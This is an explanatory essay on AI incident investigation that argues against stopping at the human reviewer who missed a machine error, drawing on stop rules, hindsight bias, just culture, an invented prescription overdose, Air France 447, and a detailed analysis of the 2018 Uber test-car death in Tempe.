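# Investigating AI Incidents Without Stopping at the Human Who Failed to Catch Them

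## What it means to stop an investigation at the nearest human

An AI incident is an event in which the use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. Afterwards, the organisation that ran the system or a regulator usually investigates by reconstructing what happened, naming causes and recommending changes. Many AI systems work under a human reviewer whose job is to check, approve or stop what the system does, such as the safety driver in a test car or the engineer who approves a change that an AI agent wrote. When the system's output is wrong and harm follows, the reviewer has failed to catch it, and investigators may be tempted to end the inquiry there. Investigators in aviation, nuclear power and medicine faced the same temptation long before AI, and most of the ideas for getting past it come from people who studied crashes, reactor accidents and drug errors.

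In an invented case, a hospital uses an AI tool that drafts prescriptions from patients' notes. A nurse in the emergency department records a child's weight in pounds, as 44. The tool treats the figure as kilograms and, at 7 milligrams of the antibiotic gentamicin per kilogram, drafts a dose of 308 milligrams. The child weighs 20 kilograms and should get 140 milligrams. A pharmacist approves the draft, the ward gives the drug as labelled, and the overdose damages the child's kidneys. The hospital's safety committee finds that the pharmacist had the draft on screen and clicked "approve". It records the cause as "reviewer error", sends the pharmacist on a refresher course and emails the department a reminder about checking doses.

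Everything the committee wrote down is true, but it never asked why the tool accepted a weight without a unit, or whether anyone had tested it on notes from a department that weighs children in pounds. It did not look at the approval screen, which showed the dose but kept the weight on a second tab, so 308 milligrams, an ordinary amount for an adult, did not stand out in a queue of adult prescriptions. Nobody counted how many drafts the pharmacist had to clear in an hour, or how many hundred correct ones had come before. Somebody had switched off the dispensing software's maximum dose for children. Two pharmacists on other shifts had caught the same mistake the month before and corrected it by hand. Those were near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, and the hospital gave staff no way to report them.

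Each of these is a contributing factor, meaning a condition that made the incident more likely or worse, whether or not it could have caused the incident alone. The refresher course changes none of them, so the next pharmacist will work with the same screen and queue.

### Why the inquiry ends there

Investigations stop at the pharmacist for mostly mundane reasons. The pharmacist was the last person responsible for checking, so anyone working backwards from the harm soon reaches that approval. The pharmacist's name is also in the log, whereas the decision to put the weight behind a tab was made at a supplier's design meeting that nobody from the hospital attended. Retraining one person also takes only an afternoon.

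Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied how people run complex plants, used the term "stop rule" for the criterion, stated or unstated, by which an investigator stops asking why. Every cause has earlier causes, so the investigator has to stop somewhere. In a 1990 paper on causality in accident analysis, Rasmussen wrote that analysts tend to stop when they run out of information, when they reach a familiar kind of abnormal event that seems to explain the rest, or when they find something they know how to cure. The pharmacist's case meets all three conditions. The hospital can't get the supplier's test records, "somebody didn't check" is a familiar explanation, and a course already exists. What counts as familiar or curable also depends on the investigator, so a designer, a supervisor and a judge can find three different causes for the same accident. In *The concept of human error*, Rasmussen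 observed that analysts typically assign the "root cause" to someone directly involved in the flow of events, such as a pilot or a train driver, and that great effort then goes into training schemes and safety campaigns.

Most investigators now describe the alternative in terms supplied by the British psychologist James Reason. Active errors, as *It is time to talk about people* summarises them, are the unsafe acts of people in direct contact with the patient or the machine. Latent conditions are weaknesses in design, staffing, rules or management that exist before the incident and help cause it. Reason pictured an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese, and an accident as the moment when the holes line up. In the hospital, the click on "approve" is the active error. The missing unit, the second tab, the disabled limit and the crowded queue are latent conditions, and somebody could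 have found every one of them before any child was hurt. As *Creating European guidelines for Chiropractic Incident Reporting and Learning Systems (CIRLS)* paraphrases him, Reason held that people prefer to blame an individual because it is easier and emotionally more satisfying than going after an institution.

Some safety researchers now find the Swiss cheese model too simple. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) compare AI practice with past industrial disasters and object that the model assumes failures occur at random. They argue that accidents arise from interactions between components, and can happen even when every component meets its specification. The dosing case partly fits this description. The nurse recorded the weight accurately and the tool multiplied correctly, but the error arose in the handover between them. An investigator who looks only for a broken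 part, human or mechanical, may find none and settle on the pharmacist by default.

### What knowing the outcome does to an investigator

The safety committee knew the outcome, which the pharmacist could not have known. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think an outcome was easier to foresee than it was, once it is known. Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, published in 1975 and reprinted in 2003, provided the founding evidence for this bias.

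Baruch Fischhoff gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an obscure event, such as the war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Some students read no ending, while others read an extra sentence saying which outcome had occurred, usually falsely. Students who read no ending put the chance of a British victory at 33.8% on average, compared with 57.2% among those told that the British won. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across different stories and groups. In all 24, students rated an outcome as more likely if they had been told it happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. Students who believed the British had won gave extra weight to a line about officers who learned caution after sharp reverses, much as a committee that knows about an overdose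 will focus on the number 308.

Two follow-up experiments come closer to an investigator's work. Fischhoff told 80 students to answer as they would have if they had not known the ending, which is roughly the instruction a fair-minded committee gives itself. The gap shrank only slightly, to 9.2 points. He then asked 94 students to guess how others who did not know the ending had answered, and those who knew it still guessed too high, by 8.7 points.

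It is now less clear how far to rely on these numbers. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the study. One, with 890 participants, succeeded and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations, but the other two failed. Seda and colleagues (2025) report one of the failures in *Hindsight Bias*. They ran a preregistered repeat of the "ignore the ending" experiment with 431 Brazilians and found a pooled effect of only 0.12. The bias may well be weak when people read neutral stories about strangers.

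Two recent experiments on medical incidents found outcome bias, a close relative of hindsight bias in which people judge the same act more harshly when it ends badly. In *Investigators are human too*, Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025) gave 212 people three incident descriptions, one of them about a wrong dose, together with an investigation's findings, and varied only the harm to the patient. On a five-point scale, average ratings of staff responsibility rose from 2.99 when the patient came to little or no harm to 3.25 when the patient died. Punitive recommendations rose from 42 to 67, out of roughly 800 in each condition. People with patient-safety expertise were more lenient, but 10 of the 41 experts still chose a punitive measure after a death, compared with 6 after little or no harm.

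These shifts are modest, and the experts are few. *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* found a larger effect among 62 supervisors of trainee family doctors, who scored identical diagnostic reasoning at 6.26 out of 10 when the case ended well and 5.25 when it ended badly, on a scale where 5 is a fail. If the child's kidneys had recovered overnight, the committee would probably have judged the same click by the pharmacist more favorably.

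Fischhoff concluded that when information is limited, some surprises and failures are inevitable, and that it is "both unfair and self-defeating" to harshly criticize people who err in fallible systems without doing something to improve those systems.

### The moral crumple zone

Stop rules and hindsight would lead an inquiry towards the nearest person in any workplace, and automation makes this more likely. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) describes this added effect with an image from car design. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a human operator who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the technology's reputation.

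Her main aviation case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. On the aircraft, an Airbus A330, computers convert the pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces on the wings and tail. In normal operation the computers block any input that would stall the aircraft, that is, tilt the wings so steeply into the oncoming air that they stop producing enough lift. Ice crystals blocked the Pitot tubes, the sensors that measure airspeed. Without airspeed readings, the autopilot disconnected and the stall protection switched off, leaving the two junior pilots in the cockpit to fly the aircraft. One of them pulled the stick back, which raised the nose and led to a stall, which pilots correct by pushing the nose down.

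The design of the cockpit made that harder to see. The two sticks gave no physical feedback, so for a time one pilot pushed forward while the other pulled back and neither knew it. When the wings reached an extreme angle of 41 degrees, the computers rejected the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right move, the reading became valid again and the warning returned. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze.

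The French accident investigators traced the accident back to the frozen tubes, and they named the system's feedback and the crew's training and communication as factors along with the pilots' responses. American news outlets led with the pilots. CNN mentioned only well down in its story that Airbus had already recognised an icing problem with these tubes on the A330 and had begun to replace them. This aircraft still had the old tubes.

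Elish traces part of the explanation to certification. Under the American rules she cites, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. The autopilot did hand over control, so under those rules it did not fail, and no certificate covers the interaction between software and crew. That left the human as the only component that could have malfunctioned. Elish acknowledges that the pilots had enough time and knowledge to recover, but she objects that responsibility stayed with them even though control had passed largely to the automation.

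Her evidence is a close reading of a few famous accidents and their press coverage, so it shows how operators can end up with the blame but not how often they do. She also describes a case in which the manufacturer's software was blamed instead. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses. The public heard about it only after months of inquiry, and the technicians had no sign of a malfunction apart from patients who reported pain. Her comparison suggests that operators are blamed fastest after a sudden, public accident in which they could see that something was wrong.

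Kroll and colleagues apply the same idea to human review of AI. Under the heading "Kick the Can", they argue that organisations often don't ask whether an AI tool suits a task at all, and leave that to the judgement of whoever works with it. Their example is close to the pharmacist's. A medical chatbot recommends drugs that the patient should not have, and the blame goes to the nurse "whose job has become the human in the loop". The nurse has to make up the difference between what the tool produces and what good care requires, often without the necessary information, because the tool does not supply it or even obscures it.

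The nurse, like the pharmacist, is an invented example, and the paper reports no new data on how hospitals assign blame. It adds to Elish's account the point that blame can be assigned before an accident. The Airbus crew became the crumple zone after the crash, through headlines and certification rules, but a company that puts a human reviewer behind an unreliable tool, without the time or information to overrule it, has already settled who will take the blame. People who supervise automation are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. They can also face criminal charges, as did the safety driver of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Elish discusses that case, as do Kroll and colleagues.

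### Just culture and the substitution test

A serious objection to all this is that some reviewers are careless. A pharmacist who approves two hundred drafts without opening one has endangered patients, and a bad screen does not fully excuse it. Saying "the system failed" can also excuse everybody, including the people who built the system. Both Elish and Kroll and colleagues discuss "the problem of many hands", in which dozens of people contribute to a failure, each can blame the others, and nobody answers for it. The child's parents may reasonably want more than a diagram of contributing factors. A comment published with NHS England's *A just culture guide* suggests that families who ask who was responsible want to know what happened and why. That is probably true of many, but Lea and colleagues found that people who had been victims of a safety incident, or had a close relative who was,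 rated staff about half a point more responsible than others did.

The usual answer in aviation and healthcare is just culture, a policy that does not punish honest error but still holds people to account for reckless or deliberate acts. *Adverse event reporting and patient safety* sets out the common three-way version, in which the response depends on the conduct, regardless of the outcome. Human error, such as a slip or a misreading, calls for redesigning the system. At-risk behaviour, where someone skips a safeguard because the danger has come to seem small, calls for coaching. Reckless behaviour, a conscious disregard of a substantial risk, may call for discipline.

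To tell these cases apart, investigators often use the substitution test, in which they consider whether a similarly qualified person in the same situation, knowing only what was known then, would have done the same. If so, there are likely to be wider issues that need attention, according to *Promote a just culture* by the NMC, the British nursing regulator.

To apply the test to the pharmacist, the committee imagines a colleague with equal training at the same screen, late in the same shift, with the child's weight hidden behind the tab and several hundred correct drafts already approved. The colleague does not know that a child is about to be hurt. If most colleagues would have approved the draft, the approval is evidence of a problem with the screen and the queue, and retraining one pharmacist will not prevent the next overdose. If most would have stopped at 308 milligrams, the committee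 has a reason to ask what was different that day. The answer could be exhaustion, poor training or indifference, but only indifference comes close to recklessness.

Committee members usually run this test in their heads, so they have to guess what people who didn't know the outcome would have done. Fischhoff's last group of students did badly at the same task. A hospital can get a better answer by putting the same draft into the queues of a dozen pharmacists in a simulated shift and counting how many approve it. But if the whole department has got used to approving drafts without reading them, they will all approve this one too, and a dangerous habit will look like an honest error.

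People also disagree about how to classify unsafe acts. Lorenzo, Gil-Hernández and colleagues (2026), in *Classifying Unsafe Health and Care Behaviors in the Context of Just Culture*, showed short films of unsafe care to 449 health workers, managers and community representatives in Spain and asked them to classify each act as honest error, at-risk or reckless. Their answers matched the researchers' classification 48.4% of the time overall and 67.4% of the time for reckless acts. Random guessing would match about a third of the time. The researchers' classification was only their own consensus, so some of the mismatch may come from their mistakes. Still, recklessness seems to be the easiest of the three to recognise, which should somewhat reassure anyone who fears that a just culture cannot distinguish carelessness from bad luck.

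The English health service separates safety investigations from decisions about blame. NHS Improvement's *A just culture guide* (2018) excluded such decisions from safety investigations on the ground that they get in the way of learning. Under its successor, NHS England's *Being fair tool* (2025), investigators check whether an agreed protocol covered the person's act and whether that protocol was workable and matched accepted practice. If the answer to either is no, they return to a systems-based investigation, which examines how people, tools, tasks and organisation interacted without seeking a single cause or culprit. They examine the individual's conduct further only if they still suspect recklessness, wilful neglect or malice. Suppose a hospital requires pharmacists to recalculate every child's dose by hand, but the queue allows twenty seconds per draft. The rule is unworkable, so investigators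 can infer little about a pharmacist who breaks it.

The substitution test also applies to people the committee never considered, and applying it to them is the better reply to the worry that "the system" excuses everyone. Would another competent designer, knowing that some departments weigh children in pounds, have built a weight field with no unit? Would another manager have switched off the maximum dose for children, and on what grounds? Elish remarks that "human error" generally refers to the operator and leaves out the designers. If other designers and managers would have chosen differently, the hospital and its supplier have their own decisions to account for, whatever the committee concludes about the pharmacist.

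## The Uber test car death in Tempe, 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. No autonomous test vehicle had killed anyone before. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. Five years later she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and Uber never faced a criminal charge.

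Police, prosecutors, a federal safety board and several academics worked from much the same evidence but stopped asking why at different points. The most detailed account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents and recommends changes. It draws on the car's data, cabin video, phone records and interviews.

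### The last six seconds

Uber had fitted an ordinary Volvo XC90 with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Uber's software used these sensors to classify each object ahead as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted where the object would go and planned the car's path to avoid it.

The software's prediction of where an object would go depended heavily on how it classified the object. It generally predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane and that an unidentified object would stay where it was. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk only if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian. Whenever it changed an object's class, it discarded the object's earlier positions. The NTSB's reconstruction shows how often this happened with Herzberg.

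| Seconds before impact | Class given to Herzberg | Predicted path and response | Driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path; not in the car's way | Looking down, since about 6 seconds before impact |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | Looking down |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane | Looking down |
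| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | Looking down |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; one-second delay begins | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; alarm sounds and software plans a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
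| 0.02 | | | Turns the steering wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later. The software had tracked Herzberg for more than four seconds before it predicted a collision. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, which would have shown her moving towards the car's lane.

By then the software could not stop the car in time, because Uber had capped automatic braking at 7 metres per second squared, roughly three-quarters of what the car could manage on that road. From 43 mph, a car braking at that rate needs about 27 metres to stop, and Herzberg was about 22 metres ahead, based on the recorded speeds. When a hazard called for harder braking than the cap allowed, the software waited one second, without alerting the driver, while it checked that the hazard was real and gave the driver a chance to take over. Uber had added the delay because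 false detections could otherwise make the car brake violently. If the car still could not avoid a collision after the delay, the software sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact.

The Volvo came with its own collision warning and emergency brake, but Uber switched both off whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the car's brake module had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road. Its emergency brake avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors, so these results are optimistic. But in physical tests by Thatcham Research in the UK, the same model also either avoided a dummy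 pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency, agreed with Volvo which system would take priority, and left Volvo's emergency brake on while Uber's software was driving.

Vasquez was looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put a phone before setting off. She looked there 23 times in the last three minutes, and spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking there. Her longest look, one lap earlier on the same stretch of Mill Avenue, lasted 26.5 seconds. Streaming records show a television programme playing on her account throughout the trip.

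The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond in time. Two seconds is not much for a driver who is surprised at night, but Vasquez had only one because she had not been paying attention. Streetlights lit the road, and nothing blocked the view. Four nights later, a police officer driving the same car could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away, although the officer was driving at 5 mph and presumably knew someone would be there.

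### Where each inquiry stopped

Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had once taken part in a public safety campaign with Uber. To avoid a conflict of interest, it passed the case to Yavapai County, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). In a short letter, Yavapai County Attorney Sheila Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and gave no reasons. She asked for more evidence about the driver but nothing further on the disabled brake or Uber's staffing. She thought the video of the collision probably misrepresented the scene, and wanted an expert to establish what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen that night". Her finding removed the conflict of interest, so the case went back to Maricopa County with Uber already cleared.

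Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023), the prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", to watch the road, and the defence replied that Uber had put her in the car without a second employee, so a crash was bound to happen eventually.

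The lawyers also disagreed about her phone use. Her defence said she had been reading a work messaging app on a company phone on her knee, while the programme played on her own phone on the passenger seat. She had earlier told the NTSB that her own phone was in her purse and that she was using the car's tablet just before the crash. The tablet's log shows no contact at that time, and the NTSB concluded that she was looking at her personal phone. She pleaded guilty, so no jury weighed these accounts.

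The NTSB also put Vasquez first, giving the probable cause as her failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It said Uber contributed through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers and a lack of measures against automation complacency, which is the tendency to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs as contributing factors. Of the report's 19 findings, two concern Vasquez's inattention and 14 concern Uber, its software or the regulators.

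The NTSB does not assign blame, but its ranking of causes is easy to read as blame. NHPR described the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the "main cause", a phrase the NTSB had not used. Marc Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, finds the ranking astonishing because the NTSB itself had explained at length that people are bad at watching reliable machines. He suspects that "probable cause" follows an old convention in transport safety, under which the event closest to the accident is the cause and everything earlier merely contributes. The NTSB report does not define the term, so this is an informed guess. If he is right, the convention acts as a stop rule, and the last person able to act will usually be ranked first.

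Green prefers to ask who had the most time and knowledge to prevent the death. Uber had months, whereas Vasquez had seconds. But he also applies this test to Herzberg, who could have waited for a gap in the traffic, and says her behaviour was probably the major cause of her death. An investigator using his test can therefore stop at one person just as easily.

### AcciMap: placing causes by level

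Rasmussen, who described the stop rules that end inquiries early, also devised a method that counters them, the AcciMap. It is a diagram on which the analyst places each event, decision and condition at the level where it arose, and draws arrows from causes to effects. The levels usually run from equipment and surroundings at the bottom, through the people on the spot, operational managers, company leaders and regulators, to national government at the top.

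In *Models and methods for collision analysis* (RAC Foundation, 2019), Stanton, Salmon and colleagues tried eight methods on the Tempe crash and recommended AcciMap for investigating road collisions. They paired it with an Actor Map, which shows the major actors who could have created the conditions for the collision (Stanton and Salmon, *Actor Map and AcciMap*). The comparison of methods rests on expert judgement, as the report acknowledges, so it does not show that investigators who use AcciMap prevent more crashes.

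The NTSB's evidence is enough to fill in every level. The bottom level includes the Volvo's disabled automatic emergency braking and parts of the street that the criminal case had no reason to consider. X-shaped brick paving across the median next to the crash site looked like a footpath, although signs prohibited crossing there. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away. The city later replaced the bricks with rocks that are hard to walk on, which protects pedestrians from every car on Mill Avenue, even if no driver is paying attention.

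The next level up holds Vasquez's glances at the phone and Herzberg's crossing. The prosecution needed little beyond this level.

At the next level of the map, operational management, Uber's staffing decisions change how the driver's conduct looks. Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road from the driver's seat, and the other sat in the passenger seat with a laptop, noting anything unusual. Uber then installed a tablet that made the notes easier to enter, and gave both jobs to the driver. The company told the NTSB that this let it run more test cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two safety drivers.

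In its reasoning, Uber treated the second person as a note-taker. The NTSB pointed out that a passenger could also spot hazards and remind the driver to watch the road, and that a driver working alone had to look away from the road to use the tablet. Vasquez had begun her training under the two-person system and switched to working alone on 25 October 2017, less than five months before the crash. Few people would stream television through a whole test drive with a colleague beside them, so an AcciMap has an arrow from the staffing decision down to her phone use.

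The way Uber's leaders ran the company explains why nobody stopped that decision. Its self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, carried out the safety manager's duties and was therefore responsible both for running the tests and for judging whether they were safe.

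Arizona required no application from a company that tested with a person in the car. An order the governor signed on 1 March 2018 did require a written statement from companies testing empty cars, but Uber always had someone in the seat, so it filed nothing. The state in effect treated the driver as the safeguard, which fits Elish's moral crumple zone unusually well. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) invited developers to submit voluntary safety self-assessments but did not publish any evaluation of those it received.

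An AcciMap still has a stop rule, which sets the stopping point at national government before the analysis starts. The analyst therefore cannot stop at the driver just because her actions are the best documented. But the arrows don't show how much each factor contributed, so the analyst must decide by other means whether the brick paving or the missing second operator mattered more.

### CAST: asking why each control was inadequate

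Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats accidents as failures of control in her book *Engineering a Safer World*. Her method for applying this theory to an accident is called CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory). The analyst first states what the system had to ensure, in this case that the car did not hit anyone in the road, and then lists every "controller" with some power to ensure it, whether software, a person or an agency.

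Thomas (2018) sets out the parts of Leveson's model. A controller acts on a process and receives feedback about it, and relies on a "process model", which is its current picture of what the process is doing. Control can be unsafe in four ways:

- the controller fails to take a necessary action
- it takes a harmful one
- it acts too early or too late
- it stops too soon or carries on too long.

For each controller in Tempe, the analyst asks what it should have done, what it did, and why its actions seemed right given its process model and feedback.

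The driving software never braked hard, and it sounded its alarm 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to help. Its process model represented a woman crossing the road as a stationary object or a vehicle in the neighbouring lane. Uber knew that the software made such mistakes and relied on the driver to correct them.

The driver, Vasquez, steered 0.02 seconds before impact, so her control action also came too late. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, which gave her a process model in which the car could handle the route. The software did not alert her while it had trouble classifying Herzberg, or when it predicted the collision and began its one-second wait. Vasquez had also stopped watching the road, which was her best source of feedback. A CAST analysis includes her conduct, along with the lack of alerts that gave her no reason to look up.

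Vasquez's supervisors could enforce a ban on phones, and the NTSB found that Uber already treated a breach as grounds for dismissal. The test cars had cameras facing the driver, but managers seldom watched the footage unless someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 drivers who had used phones, retrained nine and dismissed nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of Vasquez. Nobody had reported her, she had no disciplinary record, and she had won a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. Uber encouraged drivers to report one another, so when it removed the second operator, it removed its supervisors' most likely source of reports as well as a second person watching the road.

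Senior managers had reassuring information of their own. Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves since September 2016, and in 33 of those another vehicle had struck the Uber car. That record was little help in judging what would happen if the software failed to recognise a pedestrian. Trainers and drivers had better information. Trainers used motorised dummies to teach drivers to expect people crossing outside crosswalks, and drivers told the NTSB that they routinely met such people. But the software was not designed to assume that a pedestrian might want to cross there.

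Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, made a similar point in a statement attached to the report. He applied the phrase "automation complacency" both to the driver, who watched television, and to the company, which dropped its observer because the tests were going well.

The state of Arizona received no information from Uber about how it supervised its drivers, so it had no process model to correct.

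A CAST analysis shows that the software, Uber's managers and the state all relied on the driver to catch what they missed, and that none of them routinely checked whether she was watching the road.

The method is vulnerable to hindsight, as Fischhoff's experiments would predict. An analyst who knows how Herzberg died can easily name the control that would have saved her, and may underrate how reasonable it looked to leave that control out. CAST partly corrects for this by requiring an explanation of why each decision made sense at the time. Uber, for instance, switched off the Volvo brake because of a real technical conflict, but made the mistake of not replacing the protection it had removed.

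### Macrae's reanalysis

While the NTSB set out to explain the crash itself, *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) used it to build a general list of the ways autonomous and intelligent systems fail. Macrae collected 48 public documents: 18 from the NTSB's files, seven from Uber and 23 press reports. He labelled every relevant factor in each document, merged the labels into broader concepts, and kept refining them until the concepts accounted for all the patterns of failure he had found. He then compared the concepts with existing theories of accidents.

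The result is a framework of five kinds of "sociotechnical" risk, risk that arises from people, organisations and technology together. Macrae calls the framework SOTEC, after the initials of its categories.

Structural risks come from the way parts of a system depend on one another. One of his examples is the "failure cascade" in which a wrong classification led to a wrong predicted path, which ruled out early braking. Organisational risks include "supervisory degradation", his term for Uber's cut to one operator per car combined with the lack of routine checks on drivers' attention. Technological risks come from what the equipment can and cannot do. For example, the software lost Herzberg's earlier positions whenever it reclassified her. Epistemic risks come from how people learn about a system, or fail to. Cultural risks come from shared values, beliefs and habits.

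The press reports and company documents add details relevant to the higher levels of an AcciMap. Some drivers reportedly felt pressure to cover as many miles as possible. Staff who saw a safety problem had no power to halt testing. Engineers could put new software on public roads before it had passed any defined set of track tests. Uber had also chosen Arizona partly for its light regulation, after California revoked its licences. Uber had therefore sought out the weak oversight that the NTSB listed as a contributing factor.

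Macrae calls the framework "necessarily provisional" because it rests on a single case and some contested press reporting. With only one case, he also cannot tell which of his patterns are dangerous and which are merely common, since other companies may have tested cars with the same gaps in management and killed nobody. The categories overlap too. He files the one-second braking delay under structural risk because it let the danger grow and under technological risk because it smoothed the ride, while the lack of any alert during that second counts as organisational. An investigator can use SOTEC as a checklist of places to look, but a count of causes in each category would mean little.

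### If the driver was culpable anyway

None of this shows that Vasquez was blameless. She had at least three weeks of training, and she knew about the phone ban. The programme was already streaming when the car reached the public road. An attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. One could therefore argue that Uber's failings are real but beside the point, because Herzberg would probably have lived if the driver had done her job.

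Green replies that nobody could have watched the same dull road with full attention for 73 laps, so Vasquez behaved as anyone would. The research that the NTSB reviewed supports the first half of that claim, because it found that people monitor reliable automation poorly and do worse the more reliable it is. But Vasquez put on a television programme, which is different from letting her mind wander. The NTSB described her behaviour both as deliberate distraction and as a typical effect of automation complacency.

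Uber could have applied the substitution test, which is whether other drivers would have done the same, by checking a random sample of its cabin video to see how many drivers watched their phones. The NTSB reports no such sample. The 18 drivers managers caught show that Vasquez was not alone, but the checks were too rare and too dependent on tips to show how common the behavior was. On the present evidence, a just culture review could reasonably class her conduct as either at-risk or reckless.

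But even if Vasquez was reckless, the inquiry had good reason to continue. Uber had already treated phone use as a problem of individual drivers, banning it and dismissing nine people who broke the ban. The next driver to break it was in a car with no second operator and no working emergency brake. A more careful driver would probably have saved Herzberg that night, but the rest of Uber's 254 drivers in Tempe would still have been working under the same conditions.

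The NTSB made six recommendations and addressed none of them to drivers:

- It asked NHTSA to make the safety self-assessments compulsory.
- It asked NHTSA to evaluate them, including how companies monitor their drivers' attention.
- It asked Arizona to require an application from every tester, with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive drivers.
- It asked Arizona to have experts review each application before granting a permit.
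- It asked the association of state motor vehicle administrators to urge other states to do the same.
- It asked Uber to finish building a safety management system, meaning a formal process for finding and controlling risks across the company.

If the inquiry had stopped at Vasquez, it could not have made any of the six recommendations, because each depends on a finding about Uber or its regulators. It could have recommended little more than firing her and enforcing the phone ban more strictly.

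Some improvements would probably have come anyway. Uber suspended testing the day after the crash and commissioned an outside safety review. Before it resumed road testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in the car, installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds, and removed the one-second delay. It also changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions and to allow for people crossing outside crosswalks. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. That is encouraging, but the engineers already knew which crash they had to prevent, which is easier than anticipating a new one.

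Pennsylvania, where Uber also tested, published guidance in July 2018. State officials said much of it was a response to the crash and to how Uber had run its tests. The state does not require a testing permit, but a company that applies for one and plans to test above 25 mph must put a second person in the front or give a lone driver extra training. Officials told the NTSB that all six companies testing in the state had obtained a permit. Arizona suspended Uber's testing but left its rules for other companies unchanged. When the NTSB reported in November 2019, any other developer could still test there with one driver and without submitting an application, as Uber had.

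## Experiments on reviewers who miss machine errors and the blame they receive

Uber never measured how many of its safety drivers watched their phones, so nobody can say whether another driver in Vasquez's seat would have seen Herzberg in time. Researchers can answer that kind of question by giving the same faulty machine output to many people and counting how many accept it. Most of these experiments have tested doctors. Other researchers describe an accident to members of the public and ask who was at fault. In these studies, human reviewers miss a large share of machine errors and often get more of the blame than the machine does. But both effects vary a good deal with the design of the study, and respondents in some surveys from 2026 blamed company leaders.

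### How often reviewers accept wrong advice

In a much-cited 2023 experiment, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, recounts that the first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and that 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. Some of that gap may come from right suggestions helping readers, since the comparison is between right and wrong advice.

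Physicians trained to evaluate a language model's output critically can still be misled by its errors. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on language models that included this training. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. They averaged 73.3% on a diagnostic reasoning score, compared with 84.9% for physicians who received sound advice. They also listed the correct diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group.

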